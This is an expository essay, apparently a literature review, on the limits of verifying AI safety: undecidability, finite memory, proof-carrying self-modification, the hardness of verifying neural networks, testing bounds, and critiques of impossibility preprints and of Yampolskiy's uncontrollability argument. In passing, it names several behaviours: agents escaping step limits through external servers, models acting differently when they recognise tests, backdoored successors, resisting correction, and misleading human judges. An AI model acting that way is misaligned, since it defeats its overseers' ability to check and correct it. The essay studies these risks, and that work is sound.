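A language model can be subject to undecidability if it can use unlimited memory. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to an external memory that it could read and write, and showed that the combination exactly simulates a universal Turing machine. The model's weights stayed the same, and a set of prompts served as the program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removes the external memory. The model reads a short window that moves along its own output, so the text it has written but not yet read again serves as the memory. With a single system prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied each of the 2,027 rules that the simulation requires. The output must be able to grow without limit, as the external memory did.

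Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, in the preprint *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that a single transformer that calculates with finite precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because their transformer has to take in the whole text at once, however long it gets. They also prove that for every Turing machine there is an agent that computes the same thing, built from such transformers, a memory, simple tools and a loop.

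An agent can therefore be Turing-complete, but, as with the harmless server that simulates any Turing machine, this alone doesn't make its safety undecidable. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent whose safety can be undecidable, called a relay, which is in effect HaltHarm with tool calls. The relay asks a computer to run a program $p$ on the user's input and, if $p$ finishes, to run a dangerous program $q$. If $p$ is, for example, a universal machine, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the relay will run $q$. Their conclusion that any agent inherits the halting problem of its tools is too broad. The relay is dangerous because its designers told it to run $q$ whenever $p$ finishes. An agent that can only call a fixed list of harmless tools never runs $q$. But the list must not include a tool that runs arbitrary code, which is one of the tools that users of AI agents want most.

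### Finite memory

No real system has unlimited memory. A deployed language model has a maximum context length and a provider-set limit on the length of each answer, and its tool calls usually have time limits. An agent may also have a budget for the whole task and a fixed amount of disk space. If these limits cover everything the system can do, its behaviour during a task is decidable, and the halting problem, strictly speaking, does not arise.

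Melo and colleagues answer that checking a finite computer would require a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. They are right that the task quickly becomes hopeless, but the main obstacle is time, not memory. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states. If it receives no new input and is still running after $2^m$ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. A checker could run it and count the steps with only about twice as much memory, but for a computer with just 300 bits, the count could exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe.

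The number of inputs grows in the same way. Melo and colleagues suggest that a check should take about $2^{80}$ steps, rather than the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ needed to go through all the states of one megabit of memory. Ten characters of plain text take up 80 bits, so even at one step per prompt, $2^{80}$ steps would cover only prompts of about ten characters. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable once the context, the values and the running time have limits, meaning that a method for deciding it exists, however long it takes. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes a fast general method very unlikely.

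Limits on a system don't limit its effects. An agent with internet access can save notes on somebody else's server, start a program there, or send an email that a person acts on later. A step counter stops the agent, but it doesn't delete the notes, stop the program, or recall the email. The agent and everything it can reach still form a finite system, but the developer doesn't set that system's limits or know all its parts. For finiteness to help, the developer has to restrict both what the agent can reach and how long it runs.

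### Checking every finite configuration

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that undecidability still applies even if all hardware is finite. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"), whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and the cables that connect them.

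The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of its run, with the state, position and tape at each moment, ending with a halt. A run that halts has a finite record, so no finite structure fits this description if and only if the machine runs forever. Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify that a safety property holds on all of them.

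The preprint also concedes that certifying "any specific, fixed finite structure is decidable" by exhaustive search, though the search may take far too long. This grants most of what Melo and colleagues need, because they propose to check or filter a particular system and don't claim that anyone can certify it on every possible piece of hardware. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying AI might move to any configuration next. But any limit on total memory leaves only finitely many configurations, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when the size of the structures has no limit.

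Even without a limit on size, the theorem is about a method that works for all sentences, whereas a developer has one specification and one design. A single proof can cover infinitely many configurations. For example, computer science students learn to prove that a sorting algorithm works on lists of every length.

### Does a certificate survive self-modification?

The preprint's other main theorem is about systems that rewrite themselves. A function $\Phi$ takes any program $x$ and returns its successor, $\Phi(x)$. What the successor computes may depend only on what $x$ computes, not on how its code looks. Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program which never returns anything counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program $x$, whether the following is true:

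$$x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}.$$

Whether a program satisfies this condition depends only on what it computes, and some programs satisfy it while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

From this, Gumbau Mezquita draws the much stronger conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program's successor will be safe, even if we know that the current program is. Only a system that has stopped changing what it computes could then be permanently certified as safe, and such a system would no longer be general. Developers would therefore have to choose between generality and a lasting guarantee. The preprint extends the argument to AI systems that supervise one another.

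The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as the preprint's own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it returns an answer on every input, and each modification removes all of the program's answers except the one for input 0. The theorem holds here, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe to begin with. Once we know that the current program is safe, we also know that the modification will make it unsafe, because every modified program is unsafe.

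A different example repairs the claim. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and each successor does on input 0 what its predecessor did on input 1. We may know that a program returns 0 on input 0, but no algorithm can determine, for every such program, what it does on input 1. So for some ways of self-modifying, no general method can predict whether a safe program will stay safe.

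That is still a result about all programs, and it doesn't force the choice on any particular system. Take a program that returns 0 on input 0, and on every other input returns the number of times it has been modified. It computes a new function after every modification, yet it is always safe in the sense just given, and the proof takes one line. The example is trivial, but it refutes the claim that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Elsewhere in the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if a system may choose only from a small, fixed set of modifications. Such a system would lose some capacity to improve, and the important question is how much.

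### Successors that carry a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite increases its expected utility. A version designed for safety would have a fixed external checker with a safety specification and a set of axioms. The system could replace itself only if it gave the checker a proof that its successor meets the specification, which would include a requirement to leave the checker alone. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. If the axioms prove only true statements, every successor will meet the specification, regardless of how many there are or how much they differ from the original.

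This procedure doesn't have to solve Gumbau Mezquita's undecidable problem, because it rejects every successor that comes without a proof. In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita considers a similar arrangement and objects that the checking step has no general guarantee of correctness. The checker will reject some safe successors, as this objection may mean, but that doesn't make the system dangerous. If the objection is instead that the checker might accept an unsafe successor, it is wrong as long as the axioms and the checker are sound.

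Keeping the checker fixed helps because the system never has to prove that everything the checker's axioms prove is true. The people who chose the axioms have already decided to trust them. If the system were to replace the checker with a new one that relies on the same axioms, it would generally need that proof to show that the replacement is trustworthy. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, consistent axioms of the usual strength cannot prove this about themselves.

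The drawback is that the checker rejects some good successors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026, preprint) proves that every automatic checker that always reaches a decision must either accept some successors that are not improvements or reject some that are. The proof constructs a successor that runs the checker on its own code, then performs badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it. A checker that never accepts a bad successor must therefore reject this one, which makes it an improvement. The paper also shows that a checker that demands proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. One reason is that a successor may be better because the old program would have run forever, and no set of axioms proves every true statement of that kind.

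The phrase "infinitely many" gives little indication of how much a developer would lose. In one important case, a developer can satisfy a gate that demands only a proof of safety without losing any of the system's behaviour. Suppose that "safe" means never producing an output that the judge function $J$ rejects. If a successor is safe but nobody can prove it, a developer can put the filter of Melo and colleagues around it, and the filtered version is easy to prove safe. Since the original never produces an output that $J$ rejects, the filter never intervenes, and the two versions behave identically except that the filtered one takes longer. The result still depends on how well $J$ matches what people care about, and a conservative $J$ may block a lot of useful behaviour.

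Requiring a proof of improvement has greater drawbacks and may be unnecessary. A developer could require a proof of safety and use ordinary tests to check whether a successor is more useful, since adopting a useless successor is a much smaller mistake than adopting a dangerous one. But tests can mislead over many rounds. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates to a program that faces 100 tasks under a time limit. At first it solves all of them, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes it fast on one more task and makes it fail on another. After 50 updates, its test score has risen from 0 to 50, but the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 100 to 50. If the tests measured safety instead, a series of updates could similarly delay harmful behaviour until after the time limit.

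When no judge can recognize a danger from a single output, a proof has to deal with the model itself. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), another single-author preprint, tests a simple method for this. If one knows how far the current model is from unsafe behaviour, and how fast behaviour can change as the weights change, one can calculate how large a weight change is certain to be safe. The method accepts changes up to that size and rejects the rest. On GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019, it accepted about 35% of the safe changes.

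The 35% figure is a useful first measurement, but it has two large limitations. The guarantee for GPT-2 isn't a full proof because it depends on an estimate of how fast behaviour can change. Scrivens obtained an unconditional guarantee only for changes to at most 17,408 parameters, compared with 147,456 in the GPT-2 test. The figure also counts every safe change, whether or not it improves anything, so it doesn't measure how far a system could progress through changes this small.

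Current self-improving systems mostly do without proofs. Where proofs are unavailable, they run the modified code and use the results as feedback (*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise in which a system adopts a modification if statistical evidence shows an improvement and the risk of error stays within a limit set for the whole series of updates. This is easier to apply to models evaluated through noisy experiments, but it gives up the guarantee that no bad update is adopted.

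Whether a system that accepts only successors proven safe is still general depends on the definition of AGI. Gumbau Mezquita defines an AGI as Turing-complete and capable of open-ended self-modification, and contrasts lasting certification with unrestricted modification. Under that definition, a system limited to proven successors is not general, however many things it can do, so the choice between generality and certification is partly built into the definition. Most people use "AGI" for a system that works across domains at about human level or above, and humans do this without being able to rewrite their own brains at will. A system limited to proven successors would fall short of this standard only if reaching human level in some domains required changes that nobody could prove safe, and none of these theorems shows that such changes are required.

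## Are there too many cases to check, even where checking is possible in principle?

Developers can make a system's safety decidable by limiting its memory, inputs and running time, but checking every case may take longer than the age of the universe. They would need a shortcut, and complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives good reasons to doubt that any shortcut works for every system. Those reasons are weaker for a system that developers chose because they can check it.

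### NP-hard and coNP-complete problems

A formula that connects 100 yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not" has about $10^{30}$ possible assignments of values. If one of them makes the formula true, anyone who knows it can prove this in moments, because checking a single assignment is easy. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, there is short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this is unproven.

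For problems in coNP, short evidence exists when the answer is no. One example is deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of its variables. A single assignment that makes the formula false settles the question, but if there is none, there may be no short proof of that. This problem is coNP-complete, which means a quick method for it would solve every problem in coNP quickly. Safety has the same structure, because one input that leads to a harmful output proves a system unsafe, while a proof of safety has to rule out all such inputs.

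Even simple neural networks can be this hard to check. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study networks made of ReLU nodes, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They ask whether any allowed input leads to an output in a specified set, such as the forbidden outputs. For a given input, each node is either on or off. Once we fix which nodes are on, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard methods find the answer quickly. But a network with $n$ ReLU nodes can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-complete, repairing flaws in a proof that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Deciding whether a network is safe, meaning that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output,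 is the opposite problem, so it is coNP-complete.

Verification can be harder for transformers. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), even simple properties are EXPSPACE-complete to verify for one idealized class of transformers, in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. No fast algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem, even if P = NP.

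All of these are worst-case results. They rule out a quick method that gives the right answer for every network of a certain kind. For ReLU networks, the result assumes that NP-hard problems have no quick solutions, and its proof relies on networks that encode logical formulas. A network trained to steer a drone may be far easier to check. Großmann, who argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, accepts that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

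### What verification tools can handle

Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, and in the same paper they presented a tool for solving it. They used the tool to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, so there are up to $2^{300}$ patterns of active and inactive nodes, far too many to check one by one.

Researchers now compare such tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. α,β-CROWN starts with the range of allowed inputs and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on the value of every node. If the bounds on the output exclude everything forbidden, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the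 tool splits the problem, for instance by treating a node being on and being off as separate cases, and tries again on each part. In the worst case, it has to keep splitting until it has covered every pattern of on and off nodes, but the method is useful because good bounds often settle a huge number of patterns together.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Flan-U-PaLM, the model that Schuurmans turned into a universal computer, has 540 billion, almost 4,000 times as many. The competition also includes two transformers that classify small images, but the team that proposed these models kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. One has two layers and the other has three, and they label only about 60% of images correctly. The tools get 100 seconds to prove that no change of at most 1/255 to each colour value would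 alter the label, or to find a change that does.

That example also shows how narrow the properties are. Most are guarantees that small changes to an input won't change the answer, or that an output will stay within a given range. Nobody has written "never helps anyone build a weapon" as a condition on a network's outputs, so even a tool that could handle a model of any size couldn't prove it. A smaller problem affects even the narrow properties. Many tools assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results, and Ladner and colleagues note that this can change the verdict in borderline cases.

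Developers can make systems somewhat easier to check. For one of the two transformers, the team added a penalty for loose output bounds to the training objective. This is the trained-system equivalent of CSER's advice to write code that is easier to verify. It is unclear how much this approach can help with large language models.

### Agarwal's two theorems

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, combines this kind of hardness with the limits of testing. Agarwal supposes that one might want a procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned to be sound, complete and tractable, where "tractable" means that it finishes quickly in the sense used above. The first theorem is that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable, because checking ReLU networks is NP-hard and checking Turing-complete systems is undecidable. Agarwal acknowledges that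 deployed language models are finite, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, because it can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems that behave identically on all of these may differ elsewhere.

Agarwal's first theorem is too broad as worded. It covers every non-trivial property of a network's behaviour, which would make it a counterpart to Rice's theorem. But "gives a positive output on input 0" is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by running the network once. The hardness results show that some properties are hard to check in some networks.

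The second theorem has a more serious problem, which is that it holds only for testers who see nothing but a system's outputs. In Agarwal's own example, a system has one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if its input is greater than $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no inputs in that interval cannot tell them apart. However, Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the system itself, so the procedure can read $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05, which takes one step and is always correct. For anyone who has the weights, the obstacle is the computational one in the first theorem.

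Agarwal also tested whether a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden nodes would output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A simple bound-propagation method proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but it failed on the whole region, where its lower bound on the output was only 0.0002. It failed because its bounds were loose, though Agarwal presents the result as the gap that the second theorem guarantees. The method's success on the smaller boxes shows that one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. The full region can also be checked exactly. Each hidden node switches on or off along a straight line through the square, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most $1 + 32 + 496 = 529$ pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output there is at a corner. A program could check all the corners in a fraction of a second and either prove the property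 or find a point where it fails.

The most useful part of the preprint is its account of the guarantees that remain possible. Developers can accept long running times and use exact solvers, which Agarwal considers practical for parts of moderate size such as embedded controllers. They can prove a property for only a limited region of inputs. Or they can accept a statistical guarantee from tests, as all current evaluations of alignment do. Agarwal asks anyone who claims that a system is safe to state which of the three requirements they gave up, which inputs the claim covers, and what falls outside it. This is good advice even if the theorems don't hold as stated.

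### How much can testing show?

Suppose that a system fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and that testers draw $n$ inputs independently and at random. The chance that they see no failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$:

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. With 300 trials, they can rule out a rate above 1%. To rule out a rate above one in a billion, which might matter for a system that answers billions of requests, they need about three billion trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

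At one trial per second, three billion trials would take 95 years, or three and a half days on 10,000 copies of the system. That may be feasible for short questions. But if each trial is a three-hour task for an AI agent, the same 10,000 copies would need more than a century. Somebody or something must also recognize every failure, and if the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles.

The calculation assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the tests, and the bound can be worthless if they don't. Suppose a system fails only on one kind of request, which makes up one in ten billion test cases. There is about a 74% chance that three billion trials would include no such request, in which case the testers would report a failure rate below one in a billion. If one in a thousand real requests is of this kind, the true rate is a million times their bound.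 In general, if no kind of input is more than $k$ times as common in deployment as in the tests, the failure rate is at most $k$ times as high. If deployment includes inputs that can't occur in the tests, no such $k$ exists.

This worry is plausible because some real users search for failures. A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. A filter on a deployed model would at least check the real inputs, but Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues proved in 2026 that in some settings no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

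A proof has an advantage over random testing because it holds for every input in the region it covers, however rare. The difficulty is choosing a region that includes the inputs the system will receive in use, which Agarwal thinks is harder than the verification itself. Testers can also do better than random sampling when they know what to look for. In the example above, a single test with the rare kind of request would have revealed the problem. The figure of three billion applies to dangers that nobody has thought of, or that nobody knows how to trigger.

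### *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap*, a single-author preprint by Yao (2025), makes the far stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao acknowledges that large language models helped develop the proofs, and wrote in June 2025 that a computer check of the main theorems was still in progress. Of the preprint's five "pillars of impossibility", the computational and geometric ones come closest to being mathematical theorems about AI systems.

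The computational pillar starts from the correct observation that checking whether a policy (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) is safe on every input is at least as hard as a coNP-complete problem. Given a formula with $m$ variables, Yao constructs a policy that acts safely on an $m$-bit input if that input makes the formula true, and unsafely otherwise. The policy is safe on every input if and only if the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

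Yao then claims that the problem stays equally hard if people tolerate some errors, and that a tolerance of one in a billion falls "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. The claim about complex systems is backwards, because the proof only works for tolerances below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the length of the input in bits. With $2^m$ equally likely inputs, an error rate below $2^{-m}$ means no errors at all. A tolerance of one in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only if the input has at most 29 bits, which is less than four characters of text, and a computer can try all of the 537 million or fewer possible inputs. For longer inputs the theorem doesn't apply, and about three billion random tests without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

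Yao argues that the worst case matters because a highly capable system, or somebody attacking it, will search for the rare inputs on which safety fails, so good average behaviour is little comfort. This is a serious point about inputs, and it is why the $3/n$ bound gives so little protection against an adversary. But the hardness results are about the worst systems, and a developer can choose the system and reject one that is too hard to check. A developer who doesn't trust whoever produced the system has to worry about both the worst inputs and the worst systems. Yao describes policies with a cryptographic backdoor, a hidden trigger that nobody can find without breaking a code. If an untrusted AI designed its own successor, people might face something similar, and they would have to demand a proof of safety or refuse to run it.

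### Do safe policies have measure zero?

The geometric pillar is the claim that safe policies have measure zero. A set has measure zero if it has no volume, like a line in a room. A point picked at random has zero chance of landing in the set, even if the set contains infinitely many points. Yao claims that the weights of safe ReLU networks form such a set, and concludes that finding a safe network would take a computer larger than the known universe.

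The proof defines a safety margin $M(w)$ for a network with weights $w$, and counts the network as safe if the margin is at least $\varepsilon$. Yao argues that a small change to the weights of any safe network can push the margin below $\varepsilon$. This is true if the margin is exactly $\varepsilon$. But Yao also states in the proof that the margin varies continuously with the weights, so if the margin is above $\varepsilon$, a sufficiently small change will keep it there. Every network with a margin above $\varepsilon$ therefore lies in a small ball of safe networks, which has positive volume. So the set of safe networks has measure zero only if no network has a margin above $\varepsilon$, which Yao doesn't show.

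A simple example shows the mistake. Suppose a system multiplies its input, a number between 0 and 1, by a weight $w$, and an output above 1 counts as unsafe. The system is safe for every $w$ up to 1, so the safe weights do not have measure zero. Yao's simulation also fits poorly with the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen safety threshold of 1%. If such policies had measure zero, we would expect to find none. The threshold is looser than perfect safety, but Yao presents the result as support for the theorem.

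Even if safe policies did have measure zero, we could conclude little about whether training would find one, because training doesn't pick policies at random. It starts with random weights and changes them step by step in a direction that improves the score. Trained networks routinely write grammatical paragraphs, even though a network with random weights has practically no chance of writing one.

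The same problem affects Yao's counting argument. There are $2^{2^m}$ functions that turn $m$ bits into a yes or a no, and Yao assumes that exactly one of them is safe. For $m = 10$, that is one function in about $10^{308}$. But only one of these functions gives a yes exactly when at least five of the ten bits are 1, and a network with a single node can compute it. The argument would rule out learning any skill that requires one particular function. It is also strange to assume that only one function is safe. If safety only requires the answer "no" on 10 of the 1,024 possible inputs, one function in 1,024 is safe.

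Yao tries to cover training with a further theorem, which states that a typical training path never meets the safe set if that set has at least two fewer dimensions than the whole space. For example, a random curve through a room will miss a given thread. Yao has to add the smaller dimension as an axiom, because it doesn't follow from the set having measure zero. A sheet of paper with no thickness also has zero volume, but a curve can easily pass through it. Training paths also aren't random curves. If training in a space with coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$ reduces $x^2 + y^2$, it moves from any starting point towards the line where $x$ and $y$ are both 0, and gets arbitrarily close to it.

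A better argument would look only at the networks that training tends to produce, which score well on the training data. If most of these behave badly in situations the data doesn't cover, a trained network will probably be unsafe. This could be true, but it is an empirical question about training, and we can't answer it by measuring what share of all possible weights is safe.

Yao's statistical pillar comes closer to this argument. A system needs more than $1/p$ real-world samples to encounter a type of disaster that occurs with probability $p$, so it can't learn from experience to avoid very rare ones. This is a fair objection to learning from experience alone, but developers can also train systems on simulated or written examples, just as pilots practise engine failures that most will never have in flight.

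### Must useful networks fail everywhere?

In a second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) applies similar reasoning to neural networks as universal approximators. A type of network is a universal approximator if, given enough nodes, it can come as close as one likes to any continuous function. Yao claims that every useful network of this kind has catastrophic failures densely spread through its input space.

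The first theorem again concerns a "randomly chosen network". It is then extended to trained networks on the grounds that a universal approximator can approximate badly behaved functions and must therefore behave badly. This confuses what a type of network can represent with what a particular network does. Similarly, the fact that a virus can be written in a programming language doesn't make every program in that language a virus.

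The word "catastrophe" is also misleading. In the mathematics Yao borrows from, it refers to places where a function's behaviour changes in a certain abrupt way, and for ReLU networks Yao counts the boundaries between linear pieces. The function that outputs $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise has such a boundary at 0. Its slope changes there, but its output doesn't jump, and the change needn't harm anyone. Yao's formula also implies that almost no inputs are safe in any sufficiently large network. But a network of any size gives the same output for every input if all the weights in its last layer are zero.

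Yao points to a real phenomenon, since researchers can often find adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a completely different answer. This is strong evidence that many trained networks are fragile, but it doesn't show that fragility is unavoidable at almost every input. For example, when the α,β-CROWN team prepared the transformer task for the verification competition, they left out images for which a simple method could already prove that no small change alters the label.

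Yao uses corollaries of the main theorem to argue against interpretability research, automated verification and AI-assisted safety research. Yao claims, for instance, that any system that verifies networks must itself be a universal approximator and is therefore unsafe. But a verifier can be an ordinary proof checker, which doesn't need to approximate anything.

### From imperfect training to a limit on optimization

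Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, offer a more careful argument, because it concerns what training does and not how many policies are safe. The paper comes from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris. It starts with the assumption, which the authors consider common but rarely examined, that a trained model satisfies the objective that its developers specified. They measure how far a trained model $\hat{f}$ falls short of the best possible function $f^*$ by comparing their losses $\mathcal{L}$, where a lower loss is better:

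$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{f}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \text{optimization error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}.$$

The optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the weights that fit the training data best. The estimation error arises because the training data are a finite sample of the situations the model will meet. The approximation error arises because a finite network can't represent every function. Maier and colleagues write that none of the three can be negative. This isn't quite right for the optimization error, because a model whose training stops early sometimes does better in new situations than one that fits the training data as closely as possible. But the total can't be negative, and in practice it is above zero, so the assumption is strictly false.

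The specified objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want, since nobody can write down human preferences in full. Maier and colleagues connect this gap to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Suppose a company rates job candidates by a test score that usually reflects ability, but one candidate in 10,000 is mistakenly given a large, random number of extra points. If the company picks the top scorer of ten, it will probably get somebody good. If it picks the top scorer of a million, it will almost certainly get the person with the most extra points, whose ability is likely to be average. If the mistakes tend to favour bad candidates, for instance because of cheating, picking the top scorer of a million gives a worse result than picking at random.

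Recent mathematical work, which Maier and colleagues summarize, shows that the effect of further optimization depends on how often extreme values occur in the error compared with the true goal. Optimization still helps if extreme errors are rarer, but if they are more common, it becomes either useless or harmful, and in the harmful case it may reduce performance on the true goal without limit. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy does not constrain. They add that capable agents would tend to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Because nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful, they conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on it, either by stopping training early or by restricting the size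 of the model.

The first half of this argument is sound, but it shows only that the error is above zero. The decomposition gives no minimum size for the error, so it could be tiny. A classifier that mislabels one image in a million also fails to satisfy its objective in this sense. The case for danger depends on the claim about extreme errors, where the mathematics covers only specific families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues acknowledge this and call the harmful case plausible, not proven.

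Their claim that nobody can find the turning point in advance is also less decisive than it sounds. Developers can't write the true goal as a formula, but people can often judge whether a result is good, so developers can watch for the point where the score keeps rising but the results look worse to them. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimization first improved and then reduced performance on a separate standard that stood in for the true goal. This monitoring would fail if a system became good enough at misleading the people who judge it, or if the first clear sign of trouble were already irreversible. These cases worry Maier and colleagues most, and they are a reason for caution about optimizing powerful agents without limit. But developers who can't locate the turning point can't calculate a safety margin from it, so where they set the limit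 would depend on experiments with weaker systems and on how much risk people are willing to accept.

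## What does Roman Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability establish?

Maier and colleagues want developers to limit how hard they optimize AI systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes no such precaution can be enough, because humans cannot control a superintelligence at all. He first set out the argument in a 2020 preprint and later published it in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility* as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He concludes there that humanity cannot stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own.

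Uncontrollability usually means that humans cannot reliably keep an advanced AI system's effects within the bounds they choose. Yampolskiy sets out to prove the weaker claim that people cannot have both control and safety "with 100% certainty". He thinks this is enough because he regards partial safety as no safety when a mistake could cause human extinction.

Yampolskiy looks only at what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that a method which could control such a system could control any simpler one. That is a good reason to look for a solution to the hardest case, but a proof that none exists would not show that simpler systems are uncontrollable. Even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people may be able to control a system that outperforms every chemist but cannot rewrite itself. Yampolskiy leaves average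 and easy cases to future work, though he accepts that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
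| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet, and drives to the first rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

The car relies more on its own judgement with each row down the table. Yampolskiy argues that explicit control is unsafe because people give foolish and malicious orders, and that delegated control leaves the machine in charge. In his view, implicit and aligned control are compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety. He also considers merging humans with machines, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck and the combined system to eventually bypass it.

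### The order to disobey

His proof against explicit control is based on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". Suppose somebody gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. To make this exact, let $d$ be the order "Do something that does not comply with this order". Then for every action $a$:

$$a \text{ complies with } d \iff a \text{ does not comply with } d.$$

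No action meets this condition, so no machine can obey every possible order. The trick is the same as in the halting proof.

Yampolskiy's proof using the order "Disobey!" is valid, but it only rules out a machine that obeys every order, which was never possible anyway. He says that "Disobey!" differs from an order that nobody can carry out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The two orders fail for different reasons, but the triangle order also shows, without a paradox, that no machine can obey every order.

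Useful control requires much less. Suppose a car accepts only the orders "stop", "slow down", "turn left" and "turn right". None of these refers to itself, so the paradox cannot arise, yet the passenger controls where the car goes. If the passenger shouts "Disobey!", the car can reply that it doesn't know this order and still obey the next "stop". Explicit control is dangerous because a car that takes orders literally may stop in the middle of a highway. This is a design problem and has nothing to do with the paradox.

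Yampolskiy also gives a longer version, "disobey my orders". If this refers to later orders, it isn't paradoxical, because the machine can obey it by ignoring whatever the person says next. The person would then lose control, but only because they asked to. Designers could prevent this by making sure "stop" works whatever anyone has said before.

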